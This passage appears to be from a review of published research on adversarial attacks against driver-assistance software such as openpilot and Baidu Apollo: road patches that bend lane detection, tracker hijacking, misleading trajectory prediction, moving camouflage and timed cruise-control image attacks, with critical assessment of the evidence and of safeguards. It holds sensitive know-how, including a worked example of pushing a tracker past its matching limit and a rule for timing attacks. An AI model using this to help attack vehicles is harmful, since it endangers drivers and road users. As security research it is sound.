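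For the scale model, the researchers printed a road and a patch on paper and placed openpilot's camera unit in front of them. With the patch, openpilot's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the expected 23.4 degrees. Without it, the command was 0.9 degrees to the right. The command stayed above 20 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux, and above 23 degrees from 45 camera positions. This is good evidence that the pattern survives printing and photography. But 1,210 lux corresponds to an overcast day, and direct sunlight can be around a hundred times brighter. The camera also stood still, so the test shows only that the attack works at the component level.

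The Camry test picked up where the scale-model test ended, at the lane network's output, which the researchers replaced with a false sequence recorded in the simulator. They drove at about 28 mph (45 km/h), the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage, on a little-used dead-end road with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs, five times with its front and five with its side. In ten runs without the false data, it never touched them.

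Injecting the data removed the feedback that the attack was designed to handle, because the false sequence continued regardless of the camera's view. A real network might have detected the correct lane again halfway through the swerve. The ten collisions show that openpilot and the car's other systems did not correct a sustained lane error, but the test did not measure how often a patch on a real road would cause such an error.

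On the project page for *Dirty Road Can Attack*, the researchers say they never tested the complete attack on a real vehicle because they had no private track for laying a patch and openpilot's minimum speed would have made the test dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the patch among earlier attacks and calls for closed-loop tests on hardware.

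### Whether a driver would react in time

openpilot relies on a driver who is ready to take over, so Sato and colleagues counted an attack as dangerous only if it outpaced that driver. Their limit of 2.5 seconds comes from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. They chose it over the three seconds in British guidance to avoid exaggerating the danger. The choice makes little difference to the result, because the car reached the line in about 0.9 seconds, sooner than even the shorter reaction times that Jing and colleagues cite would allow.

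The car's movement also gives the driver little warning. If the steering angle grows steadily, the sideways displacement grows with the cube of time, so the car covers only an eighth of the distance to the line in half the time it takes to get there.

Using reaction time this way has two weaknesses. First, the handbook's figure is for braking. Sato and colleagues argue that it also suits a driver who must take back the steering from the car, but a driver whose hands are on the wheel might feel it turn and resist sooner. Second, a car can touch a lane line without crashing. The driver may have no time left if there is a barrier or an oncoming truck alongside, but a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds might still recover if the next lane is empty.

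An alert driver could also take over before reaching the patch, but most of the 100 drivers that Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) surveyed online in *WIP* said they would not. They looked at pictures of the road ahead and decided whether to take control from the lane-centring system. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% chose to take over 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, about the same as with a clean patch. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% chose to take over just before it began to affect the steering.

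The survey supports the claim that the patch doesn't look dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of how drivers would behave on the road. The researchers excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, which left people who trusted the system. They also used still pictures, and a participant who decides not to take over when shown a picture may still grip the wheel more firmly when driving towards a strange patch of road.

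Sato and colleagues consider whether the patch itself might make drivers more alert. The steering error begins about one second before the car reaches the line. If moving the hands takes 0.75 seconds, the driver has only about 0.25 seconds to notice and understand the error. A driver who is not watching is even less likely to react in time. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

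### Whether another safety system would help

In the Camry, openpilot's lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane data as the steering. Toyota's forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and Toyota's automatic emergency braking never activated.

The researchers attribute this to Toyota's cautious settings, under which the car brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. They also cite an earlier test in which emergency braking in popular cars failed 60% of the time, but the news article they reference is about pedestrians. The cardboard boxes were also smaller than the targets carmakers use in such tests, and they stood outside the lane, so they were not in the car's path until it swerved. The warnings show that the car detected the boxes at least some of the time. The car might have braked for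 a truck, so the ten runs are weak evidence about emergency braking in general.

Filtering the camera's pictures did not help either. Sato and colleagues tried five standard methods, including compression, blurring and added noise. Each could weaken the attack, but only at settings that also made openpilot leave its lane in normal driving. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time at settings that left normal driving intact. They suggest comparing the detected lane with a detailed map instead. The patch can't alter the map, but the map must be current and the car must know its position accurately enough to avoid false alarms.

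### How much the attack depends on inside knowledge

The researchers computed the patch with white-box access, using the network's parameters to calculate the gradients. Anyone can get this access to openpilot by downloading the software. For a closed system, they assumed the attacker would reverse-engineer a car of the same model. The attacker also needs a recording of the road and a chance to cover part of it.

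Sato and colleagues also tried patches computed for one version of openpilot on two others. The three networks differed considerably in design, and the patches succeeded in 63% of cases on average. But the same company, comma.ai, developed all three, so this is weak evidence that a patch would fool a Tesla or a Cadillac. They say they could not test that because no other production system of this kind was open source.

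In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) connected four public lane-detection networks to openpilot's steering software and simulated 40 highway attacks on each. Patches computed with white-box access pushed the car out of its lane in the intended direction in 70% of cases on average. When the researchers instead estimated the gradients by repeatedly querying the network, the average fell to 43%. They also used repeated queries to choose where to draw a single line, which worked in 65% of cases.

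A simple line was therefore nearly as effective as a white-box patch on these networks, although it had done much worse on openpilot. This partly supports Marchiori and colleagues' view that attackers may not need a sophisticated method. However, a driver would find a new white line easier to notice and understand. Sato and Chen call both query-based attacks black-box, but the search used the exact lane positions and confidence scores that each network produced. By Shen and colleagues' stricter definition, both attacks are grey-box.

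The strictly black-box evidence comes from testing white-box patches on networks they weren't made for. Counting deviations to either side, this worked in 48% to 95% of cases across the 12 possible pairings, and in 83% on average. That rate is much higher than the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues found for sign attacks on production cars, but the four networks were all trained on the same public set of road images. They also drove poorly even without an attack, with three of them straying at least 0.735 metres from the human driver's path in 20% to 30% of drives. A manufacturer's network trained on its own data might be much harder to fool with a patch made for another network.

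Sato and Chen also found that the usual accuracy scores for lane detection were a poor guide to safety. LaneATT scored best on ordinary road pictures but was among the easiest to steer off course. PolyLaneNet had the worst scores and was the hardest to steer off course, perhaps because it tends to predict straight lines, which suit highways.

### Newer versions of openpilot

comma.ai has since replaced the parts of openpilot around which the researchers designed the attack. According to *openpilot 0.11*, a release announcement, the company began shipping models in 2021 that did not refer to lane lines. *openpilot 0.9.7* describes a network that directly predicts how sharply the car should turn, and *openpilot 0.10* reports the removal of the separate steering controller.

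An attacker can therefore no longer rely on bending the detected lane lines. But an attacker with white-box access may no longer need that substitute for the turn itself, because the network's own output now determines the turn and the search can differentiate it. Since version 0.9.7, the network has also received its own previous prediction as an input, which makes steering smoother. The effect of this newer memory is harder to predict, because it could help openpilot resist a brief error or carry a sustained one forward.

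There seems to be no published test of the dirty road patch on any of these versions. The closest is *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, which used version 0.9.7 in a simulator. Its researchers altered the network's predicted turn directly, by an amount based on earlier studies, whenever the car crossed the place where a patch would be, rather than showing the network a patch. The results therefore depend on the assumption that a patch can still cause the error. Without intervention, every steering attack ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it. A simulated driver with a 2.5-second reaction time prevented about half of the accidents. The light patches that made a car with a Comma 3X leave its lane are better evidence that attackers can still mislead openpilot through the road surface, but they do not show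 whether a patch computed for a whole approach would still have an advantage.

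## Attacks on how a car tracks and predicts other vehicles

The dirty road patch had to mislead openpilot in frame after frame, because a single misread frame barely moved the car. Software that tracks other vehicles stores an estimate of each one's position and speed, and keeps using that estimate when the detector misses the vehicle. An attacker may need to alter only a few frames to corrupt it.

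No one seems to have published a test of an attack on tracking or prediction against a production car's own software. The evidence comes from recorded video, simulators and a display mounted on a real car.

### How a tracker follows a vehicle

Multiple-object tracking turns separate detections into tracks, which are records of how each object moves. Most trackers do this in four steps.

1. Matching. The tracker predicts where each known vehicle should appear in the new frame and compares the predicted boxes with the detector's boxes. It usually measures the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, and rejects pairs that overlap too little.
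2. Estimating velocity. If a detection lies to the left of the prediction, the tracker moves its estimate to the left and also adjusts the vehicle's estimated velocity.
3. Creating a track. The tracker starts a track only after detecting an object in H frames in a row, so that a brief false detection has no effect.
4. Deleting a track. The tracker drops a track only after R frames in a row without a match, so that a few missed detections don't make a vehicle vanish.

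Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R. At 30 frames per second, that is 6 and 60 frames. (They are not the Jia and Lu who attacked traffic signs.)

For the second step, many trackers use a Kalman filter, which weighs each new detection against the prediction. In simplified form:

p = p⁻ + K(z − p⁻)

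v = v⁻ + B(z − p⁻)

Here p⁻ and v⁻ are the predicted position and velocity, z is the detected position, and p and v are the corrected estimates. K and B set how strongly a detection changes those estimates. A real filter recalculates both from the expected noise, but the following example fixes K at 0.5 and B at 0.2.

Suppose a stationary vehicle appears 100 pixels wide, at horizontal position 0. The tracker matches two boxes if their overlap is at least a third of the total area they cover, so boxes of this size can be offset sideways by up to 50 pixels. In frame 1, the attacker hides the real box and adds a false one at position 50. In frames 2 and 3, the attacker only hides the real box.

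| Frame | Detector's output | Predicted position | Corrected position | Velocity (pixels per frame) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False box at 50 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | Nothing | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| 3 | Nothing | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | Real box at 0 | 55 | No match, stays at 55 | 10 |

The detector works again in frame 4, but the real box is now too far from the prediction to match. The tracker treats it as a new object and gives it a track only after six detections, in frame 9. The old track keeps moving sideways. Half a second after the last false frame, it has reached 195 pixels. If the vehicle is 1.8 metres wide, that is about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. With R at 60, the false track lasts until frame 61, so an attack lasting a tenth of a second causes an error that continues for almost two seconds afterwards.

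If the attack had ended after one or two frames, the real box would still have matched and pulled the track back. Hiding the vehicle for three frames without the false box would have had no effect, because the track would have stayed at 0.

### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues named this attack tracker hijacking and described two uses for it. In a move-in attack, the track of a parked vehicle drifts into the car's path, which may make the car brake unnecessarily. In a move-out attack, the track of a vehicle ahead drifts out of the car's path, which may make the car hit the real vehicle.

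The researchers picked 20 suitable clips from 100 randomly chosen dashcam videos, 10 for each use. They had white-box access to the detector, YOLO v3, and knew how the tracker worked. The attack altered only the recorded images, changing a small area on the back of the target vehicle. It succeeded if the tracker could no longer match the real vehicle to any existing track after the attack ended.

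On average, a hijack took two or three false frames. Jia and colleagues report that with three false frames, hijacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the vehicle. Hiding sometimes worked because the vehicle's apparent motion could change while the detector was missing it, which left the old prediction in the wrong place.

This directly compares a sequential and a non-sequential attack on the same software, and the sequential one did far better. But it compares them after the same number of fooled frames, so it doesn't account for how hard it is to fool the detector. Making a box vanish is easier than making it vanish and reappear slightly to one side.

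The study is also the source of the estimate that an attack on detection alone can succeed in 98% of frames without affecting the tracker. With R at 60, one correct detection in every 60 frames keeps a track alive, so an attack can succeed in 59 of every 60 frames (98.3%) and still not delete it. The estimate assumes that the attack's failures are evenly spaced, which is a worst case for the attacker. An attack that works in only half of all frames can still delete a track if it succeeds in 60 frames in a row.

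A high R protects against hiding attacks but makes a hijack last longer. In the example above, lowering R to 5 would remove the false track a tenth of a second after the attack, but an attacker could then delete a real vehicle's track by hiding it for five frames. Jia and colleagues tested this lower setting, and a hijack still took two or three frames. They say real systems often use lower values than the recommended ones, which would make the false track disappear sooner.

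### ControlLoc, a hijack using a display on a real car

In October 2025, *ControlLoc*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, reported the first hijack of this kind to work outside recorded images. When the team rebuilt the 2020 method for making the false boxes, it succeeded in about 21% of digital tests and in none of the physical ones. They say the earlier evaluation had set the positions of the false boxes by hand instead of getting them from a fooled detector. If so, the figure of nearly 100% shows how vulnerable the tracker is, not how often the whole attack would work.

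ControlLoc prepares the attack in two stages, the first of which finds where on the target vehicle's rear a pattern most influences the detector. Patterns placed there succeeded in 85% of tests, compared with 20% for patterns placed at random.

The second stage computes the pattern. A program first chooses the false box, moving it as far as possible in the desired direction while keeping enough overlap for a match. It must then suppress the real box, make the detector report the false one, and correct the false one's position and shape. The older method pursued these goals together, and progress on one undid progress on another. ControlLoc first gets the detector to report only the false box and then refines that box's position and shape.

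The attacker needs video of the road where the attack will take place and white-box access to the detector. The only thing the attacker needs to know about the tracker is how much overlap counts as a match, which varies little between trackers. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) warn in *F&F Attack* that attacks on the matching step may depend on the design of one particular tracker. ControlLoc's digital tests partly address this concern. Across four detectors, four trackers and two collections of driving video, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time and took 2.8 frames on average. Its lowest success rate for any tracker was 96.9%, against Baidu Apollo's.

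#### The physical tests

The researchers mounted a 32-inch monitor on the back of a real car and played an ordinary advertisement with four altered frames, one to shift the car's bounding box and three to hide it. They filmed the car while approaching it at constant speed along four lines, against six backgrounds and in three kinds of light, with five clips for each combination. They then ran the 360 clips through Apollo's detector and tracker, so no car drove itself or reacted to the attack during the test.

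The hijack worked in 79% of the clips. Its success rate was 87% under cloud, 77% in sunshine, which made the display look dim, and 73% at night, when the display caused glare. Move-in attacks succeeded in 87% of clips and move-out attacks in 70.5%.

This attack involves time in two ways, through the tracker's memory and through the changing picture. Ma and colleagues say that a fixed print can't meet the attack's demands, but their earlier results cast doubt on this. The first version of the paper, *ControlLoc* (2024), used printed patterns on the back of a sedan and reported success in 77.5% of clips with the same Apollo software. That test had only 40 clips, all filmed in or on top of a parking structure, so its success rate is not strictly comparable with the later one. Still, the two rates give no sign that the changing picture adds much, and a printed pattern may be enough to exploit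 a tracker's memory.

#### Simulated collisions and emergency stops

To see what a car would do, the researchers ran Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator. They gave Apollo a false track that moved as the hijacked tracks had in the physical tests, rather than showing the pattern to the simulated camera. The simulation therefore tests how Apollo's planning handles a successful hijack, not whether a hijack would succeed.

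The paper's results conflict. Its abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of move-out runs and needless emergency stops in 96.3% of move-in runs, but its simulation section gives 72.1% and 82.9%. By either set of figures, most hijacks had a dangerous effect, and Apollo drove normally without them.

The effect of speed depended on the attacker's goal. Move-out attacks generally worked better at higher speeds, because a slow car might not reach the obstacle before the tracking error ended. Move-in attacks were less effective at high speeds, because the car could pass before the false track had moved into its path. An attacker therefore can't get the same result from every passing car, even if the hijack works each time.

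#### Whether other safeguards would catch it

A hijacked track is hard to detect because it moves the way a vehicle normally does. PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether an object labelled as a car also moves like one, missed the attack 98.8% of the time. PhySense, which also checks an object's appearance and its interactions with other objects, missed it 89% of the time.

A second kind of sensor helped more, depending on how the software used it. When Apollo combined camera and lidar but relied mainly on the camera, the attack still had its dangerous effect in 76.8% of simulated runs. When Apollo relied mainly on lidar, it could often correct the error. Ma and colleagues also suggest stricter rules for tracks that no longer match any detection, but these would make the tracker more likely to drop a real vehicle that had only passed behind a truck.

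They did not test any commercial system, and they cite Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign tests as evidence that attacks on research software often fail on production cars. Their concern about Tesla comes from an article about a Tesla patent that describes a short-term memory for hidden objects. This makes a similar weakness plausible but doesn't show that Tesla's cars have one.

### Driving in a way that misleads the prediction

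*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* studies attacks on the next stage, where a network predicts where each vehicle will go. The attacker drives a computed path that stays within one metre of a normal one, at speeds and accelerations found in ordinary traffic. This requires only a car that can follow the path precisely, without any pattern or display.

The researchers tested three public prediction networks on recorded traffic. In the tests comparing attack lengths, each network used six past positions, half a second apart, to predict the next six. The short attack altered one set of six positions to spoil a single prediction, while the long attack had to spoil every prediction over three seconds.

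| Average result, with white-box access | One prediction | Every prediction for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average position error | 239% | 142% |
| Increase in error at the last predicted point | 206% | 127% |
| Sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Forward or backward deviation | 6.31 m | 1.55 m |
| Deviations of more than half a lane width | 53.6% | 22% |

The long attack did worse because its predictions share most of their input. Six separate attacks could alter 36 positions, six for each prediction. But a real vehicle drives only one path, so six consecutive predictions use just 11 positions in total. All six use the sixth position. Placing it to the left might cause the largest error in the first prediction, while the last prediction might require placing it to the right, so the attacker has to compromise.

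This does not make the short attack more dangerous. A planner recalculates as new predictions arrive, so half a second later it may drop its response to a single bad prediction. In one of the study's examples, a three-second attack pushed the predictions only 1.27 metres to the left on average, enough to make the attacker's car appear to be changing lanes. Under Apollo's planning rules, the victim would have had to brake at 12 m/s² to avoid it. Ordinary tyres can't brake that hard, so the figure is the braking the planner would command, not what a car would achieve. In another example, the attack hid a real lane change for an extra 2.5 seconds.

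The researchers also reproduced a false lane change in a simulator with the complete Apollo 6.0 software, and the simulated car braked. This demonstration did not measure how often the attack works.

#### Why black-box attacks did as well as white-box ones

Particle swarm optimisation, the search method that the Tencent team used on Tesla's wipers, matched the white-box method because it had only a small space to search. A path of six positions has only 12 numbers, and the limits on distance and acceleration rule out most combinations, so the method can explore what remains without knowing the network's parameters. White-box access helps more with a camera image, where an attacker might change any of hundreds of thousands of pixels and needs to know which changes matter.

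But the search needs the victim's predictions to score each candidate path, which makes it grey-box by Shen and colleagues' stricter definition. Watching whether the victim brakes would reveal little about those predictions. The attacker could get them from a car with the same software, but only by gaining access to that car's computer.

An attacker who can't query the victim's model, the strictly black-box case, can compute the path on one network and use it against another. About 90% of the transferred paths increased the error, but by widely varying amounts. Against FQA, which relies mainly on a vehicle's last two positions, they caused 61% to 65% as much error as on the network they were computed for. Against Trajectron++, which uses more information about the vehicle's motion, they caused only about 16% as much. The finding that black-box attacks match white-box ones therefore holds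 only for an attacker who can query the victim's model.

Trajectron++ uses more information and was the most accurate of the three networks on normal traffic, but under attacks computed for it directly, it did worse than FQA on two of the three traffic datasets. The researchers explain that every position in a vehicle's history affects Trajectron++, whereas changes to older positions have little effect on FQA. Using more of the history can therefore give an attacker more positions to exploit. Adding a map, which the attacker can't alter by driving, reduced the average error under attack by 31%.

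### Camouflage that appears to move

ControlLoc's display has to change while the victim approaches. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, get a similar effect from a fixed pattern that covers much of a vehicle's body. As another car drives past, its cameras record the pattern from a changing angle. The researchers compute the pattern so that each new view shifts the vehicle's estimated position a little further towards the passing car's path. That car's software may then wrongly register the vehicle as cutting in.

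The attack is sequential because the camouflage depends on the order of the views, unlike a sticker designed to work from every angle. Nobody has to be on site, and the vehicle carrying the camouflage can be parked.

The study tested the attack only on datasets and in simulation, never on a real car that had been painted or wrapped. The researchers digitally added the camouflage to three frames in each of 220 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They ran the images through three public detectors and two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. The test was not closed-loop, because braking could not change the recorded images.

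In the main tests, the researchers computed each pattern on four-fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest. On average, the estimated position was off by 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. The planning software braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55.3% of cases with one set of software and 62.2% with the other. Braking at 3 m/s² is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

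The paper's headline success rate of 87.5% (seven successes out of eight) comes from a much easier test, in which the researchers computed and tested a pattern on the same eight scenes. Even the main results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers selected scenes where the viewing angle changed enough and the vehicle was close to the victim's future path.

One comparison in the study suggests that timing matters. The researchers removed the part of the calculation that rewards a shift that grows steadily from frame to frame, but still rewarded large shifts. With one detector, the shift in the last frame fell by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres. The rate of hard braking fell more, from 57.5% to 26.7% with one set of software and from 65% to 41.7% with the other.

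The smaller shift probably explains only part of this. When the researchers instead left out the random variations that make a pattern robust, the last shift was even smaller, at 0.43 metres, but hard braking remained more common, at 46.7% and 48.3%. This suggests that a steady drift affects the later stages more than an irregular shift of similar size. This result is some of the best evidence that designing an attack around timing makes it stronger, although it comes from a simulated attack on research software.

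The attack needed inside knowledge of the victim's detector. When Ju and colleagues used a pattern computed for one detector on another, the shift in the last frame never exceeded 0.13 metres, and in one pairing the vehicle appeared to move the wrong way. Transfer hardly worked for this attack, although they describe it as an option for attackers who don't know the victim's software.

### When memory multiplies an attack

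Memory makes an attack much stronger when the software carries an error forward and also keeps correct information from fixing it. A hijacked tracker extends the false movement into later frames. It also fails to correct the error, because the real vehicle's detections no longer match the old track and the tracker assigns them to a new one. The attacker therefore has to push the estimate past the matching limit only once.

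As with stored traffic signs, the benefit is greater for a false obstacle than for a missing one. At the recommended settings, a false track can last two seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 33 metres. If the car loses track of a real vehicle, it starts a new track after 0.2 seconds of normal detection, during which it travels 3.3 metres. To cause a collision by hiding a vehicle, the attacker would have to attack when the car was already very close to it, or hijack each new track.

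A prediction network helps the attacker less, because it makes each prediction afresh from a limited history, and an altered position stops mattering once it is too old. The attacker has to keep supplying altered positions, and each one has to work for several predictions. This reduces the error in any one prediction, but consistency can still be worthwhile because planning software is more likely to act on a modest error that persists than on a large one that disappears.

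An attacker can most easily keep an attack consistent over time when the scene itself provides the change. The victim's own motion gives its camera a new view of the camouflage in every frame, much as the car's steering provided new views of the road patch. However, the attacker has to design the pattern for the exact detector that will see it. ControlLoc also requires the detector's parameters, and the attack on prediction works well only with access to the network's output. None of these studies shows that an outsider with strictly black-box access could exploit a production car's memory of other vehicles.

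## Attacks timed to the critical moment in car following

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on a clear road and slows the car to keep a safe distance behind a slower vehicle. If the software overestimates that distance, the car may speed up towards the vehicle ahead. The same error has no effect on an empty road, so an attacker who can switch it on and off has a reason to wait until the car is following another vehicle.

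Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed such an attack on openpilot in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. (DNN stands for deep neural network.) Their program runs inside the car, monitors the traffic, and makes faint changes to the camera images when a collision is likely. It calculates the changes and their timing during the drive, whereas the road patch used against lane centring was fixed in advance.

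### How the attack chooses its moment

The program first calculates the headway time, which is how long the car would take to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead at its current speed:

h = d / v

Here d is the gap and v is the car's speed. The attack starts when the car is travelling faster than the vehicle ahead and h is below a safe limit, which Zhou and colleagues suggest setting at two to three seconds. To find this rule, they considered the four combinations of a short or long headway with a closing or non-closing gap. An unwanted acceleration would probably cause a crash only when the headway was short and the gap was closing. The rule needs no training data and should apply to any cruise control that does the same job.

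At 60 mph (97 km/h), a limit of two to three seconds corresponds to a gap of 54 to 80 metres. The rule does not depend on how quickly the gap is closing. A car at 60 mph that is 50 metres behind a vehicle doing 59 mph meets both conditions, although it would take almost two minutes to reach that vehicle. The "critical moment" is therefore a dangerous stretch of driving that can last for some time.

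An earlier attack used a neural network to make this decision. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, altered the camera feed of Baidu Apollo in a simulator. Their network predicted how small the car's safety margin would be after a given number of altered frames. The margin was the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus its stopping distance. The program attacked only if the predicted margin was small enough, and then altered as few frames as possible. Making a pedestrian disappear took 14 frames, or about 0.9 seconds, and making a vehicle disappear took 48.

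Apollo crashed in 299 of 568 runs (52.6%) under timed attacks and in none of 131 runs under random attacks. But the random attacks used a random target and type of deception as well as random timing, and they were run in a different traffic scenario, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from timing.

### How the vehicle ahead comes to seem farther away

Once the attack starts, Zhou and colleagues' program finds the vehicle ahead in the camera image, works out which of the vehicle's pixels most affect openpilot's estimate of the distance, and changes those pixels to increase the estimate. The camera delivers 20 frames per second, which leaves only 50 milliseconds per frame to search for a good pattern of changes. The program therefore carries the pattern over from one frame to the next, moves and resizes it to fit the vehicle, and keeps improving it.

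The attack is sequential in two ways: it waits for a dangerous situation, and it builds each pattern on the previous one.

To avoid detection, the program also penalises visible changes and aims to shift the estimated distance gradually, because a sudden jump might trigger an alarm. It keeps its changes within the range that a Kalman filter would treat as ordinary noise. In the simulations, combining the camera with radar reduced the error in the distance but did not prevent collisions.

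### The rates behind the factor of 142.9

Zhou and colleagues connected openpilot 0.8.9 to CARLA, a driving simulator, and modelled a 2016 Honda Civic on a highway in clear weather. The Civic, travelling at 60 mph, approached another vehicle from 75 metres away. The other vehicle held a steady 35 or 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35, or sped up from 35 to 50. The closed-loop tests lasted up to 50 seconds, and an attack succeeded if the Civic hit the other vehicle.

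The researchers ran their attack and three baselines 1,000 times each, at first without a driver or emergency braking.

| Timing | Change to the image | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the rule | Optimised pattern | 100% |
| Chosen by the rule | Pattern from a standard gradient method | 53.4% |
| Random | Optimised pattern | 3.5% |
| Chosen by the rule | Random noise | 0.7% |

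The paper's headline factor of 142.9 comes from dividing the optimised pattern's 100% by random noise's 0.7%. Both attacks used the same timing rule, so the factor measures only the benefit of an optimised pattern over random noise. The optimised pattern beat the standard gradient method, a stronger competitor, by a factor of 1.9. The researchers limited that method to five rounds of improvement per frame so that it could keep up with the camera.

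Timing raised the collision rate from 3.5% to 100%, a factor of 28.6. The attack needed both good timing and a good pattern, so its success can't be split between them. The ratios are also large partly because the weaker attacks rarely worked. The 3.5% rate came from 35 collisions, and the 0.7% rate from only seven.

Even the factor of 28.6 reflects the attacks' duration as well as their start time. The random attacks lasted only 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, whereas the rule also determined how long the timed attack lasted. The same group's earlier study, *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), suggests that duration matters. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues used a similar timing rule to alter openpilot's throttle, brake and steering commands in a simulator, though by ordinary hacking rather than an adversarial attack. In an example with false acceleration,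 attacks that started before about 24 seconds into the drive caused no hazard, however long they lasted within the tested range. Later ones had to last at least 1.5 seconds to cause one. If the image attack needs at least as long, about half of the random attacks in the newer study were too short to work at any moment.

The earlier study also varied start time and duration separately. It counted hazards, such as following too closely or leaving the lane, as well as accidents.

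| Start | Duration | Hazards | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the rule | Chosen by the rule | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| Random | 2.5 seconds | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| Random | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Chosen by the rule | Random, 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 26.9% | 23.1% |

Choosing the start of the attack but not its duration was no better than choosing both at random. The attack that chose both caused only a quarter more accidents than one that started at random and sent false commands for 2.5 seconds. Timing seems to matter less when the attacker controls the car directly, especially through the steering, which can cause harm at almost any moment.

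Neither study compared the timed attack with one that stayed on throughout, which would be the fairest test of timing because a pattern on the back of a vehicle is always present. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tested something close to a constant attack. It falsified the distance whenever the vehicle ahead was within 80 metres, whether or not the gap was closing. Every run without active safeguards ended in an accident. openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, but that explains only a small part of the result. The study used a newer openpilot version and a different simulator, and inserted the errors directly into the network's output, but it still suggests that an error that lasts through the approach can do as much harm as a timed one.

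Waiting until the vehicle ahead is close may also make the pattern more effective. When Zhou and colleagues added their patterns to 200 recorded highway videos, the estimated distance rose by an average of 18.7 metres for vehicles less than 20 metres away, but by only 3.7 metres for those more than 80 metres away. Some random attacks may therefore have failed because the pattern was weak at long range, even if the gap was already closing.

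### Why the attack needs far more access than a roadside object

The attacker has to read and replace the victim's camera images while the car is moving. Zhou and colleagues suggest doing this with malware in the driving software or a device connected to the car's internal network. They also assume the attacker knows the driving software in detail, either because it is public or because the attacker has taken apart a car that runs it. The attack is therefore white-box, and it also requires compromising the victim's car.

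The Tencent team, by contrast, needed inside access only to its own Tesla, not to each victim's car. But a compromised software update can spread malware to many cars at once.

An attacker who can replace camera images may also be able to send false throttle commands. Zhou and colleagues tested false commands with a simulated driver and openpilot's limits on commands in place. Without emergency braking, false commands succeeded in 81.9% of runs and altered images in 82.6%. When emergency braking used the same camera as the cruise control, false commands succeeded in only 20.3% of runs, while altered images still succeeded in 82.6% because they misled the emergency brakes too. An attacker with inside access therefore has a reason to alter the images instead of sending false commands.

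Zhou and colleagues mention that a projector or a screen on the back of a leading vehicle could avoid the break-in, but they tested neither. An earlier attack by Guo and colleagues used a large printed patch on the back of a truck. When Zhou and colleagues showed 30 people a picture of such a patch, 80% said they would take over from the car. None said so after watching videos with the faint digital pattern used in the main tests. A printed patch would need much less access, but it would be easier to notice and could not be adjusted for each frame.

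### A Lexus and a lead car made of plastic pipe

The researchers also installed the attack on a 2020 Lexus NX fitted with a Comma 3 running openpilot 0.8.9. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 metres behind another car, the altered images increased the estimated distance by an average of 16.2 metres. In simulation, errors of more than 10 metres had caused sudden acceleration.

In road tests, the researchers ran two copies of the network. The normal copy received unaltered images, while the other received altered ones and only recorded its estimates. The alterations increased the estimated distance by 15.3 metres on average, but the test could not show how the car would have reacted.

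To test the whole system, they built a full-size model of a car from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a car's rear, and pulled it along with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres away with its cruise control set to 28 mph (45 km/h). Without the attack, it slowed to about 5 mph (8 km/h) and followed at a safe distance. With the attack, it ran into the model, even though emergency braking had activated.

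This was a closed-loop, system-level failure on a real car, which is rare in this field. But Zhou and colleagues don't report how many runs they did, and the test provides little evidence about emergency braking in traffic. Plastic pipe reflects radar much less strongly than a metal car, so the braking system may have detected the model late. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers allow for a driver to react, though an attentive driver might still have braked before the warning.

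### What emergency braking and drivers can prevent

Zhou and colleagues repeated their simulations with three safeguards: a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking, and automatic emergency braking. As in the comparison with false throttle commands, their attack succeeded in 82.6% of runs when emergency braking was off or used the altered images. It still succeeded in 48.7% when emergency braking had its own unaltered camera. They explain that the car's speed and distance changed so gradually that the brakes came on too late.

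None of the attacks using random noise or the standard gradient method succeeded with these safeguards, but this result depends on the generous assumption that the driver could notice changes in the picture on openpilot's display. The gradient method's changes were visible enough to make the simulated driver intervene in every run. A real driver watching the road would not see them, because they exist only in the computer's copy of the image. In the researchers' survey, only a third of the participants said they would look at such a display for most of a drive.

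*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches* tested each safeguard separately at 50 mph (80 km/h). Zhou, the lead author of the cruise-control study, also worked on this one. The table shows the share of accidents each safeguard prevented. In the second column of results, the attack falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead and the steering at the same time.

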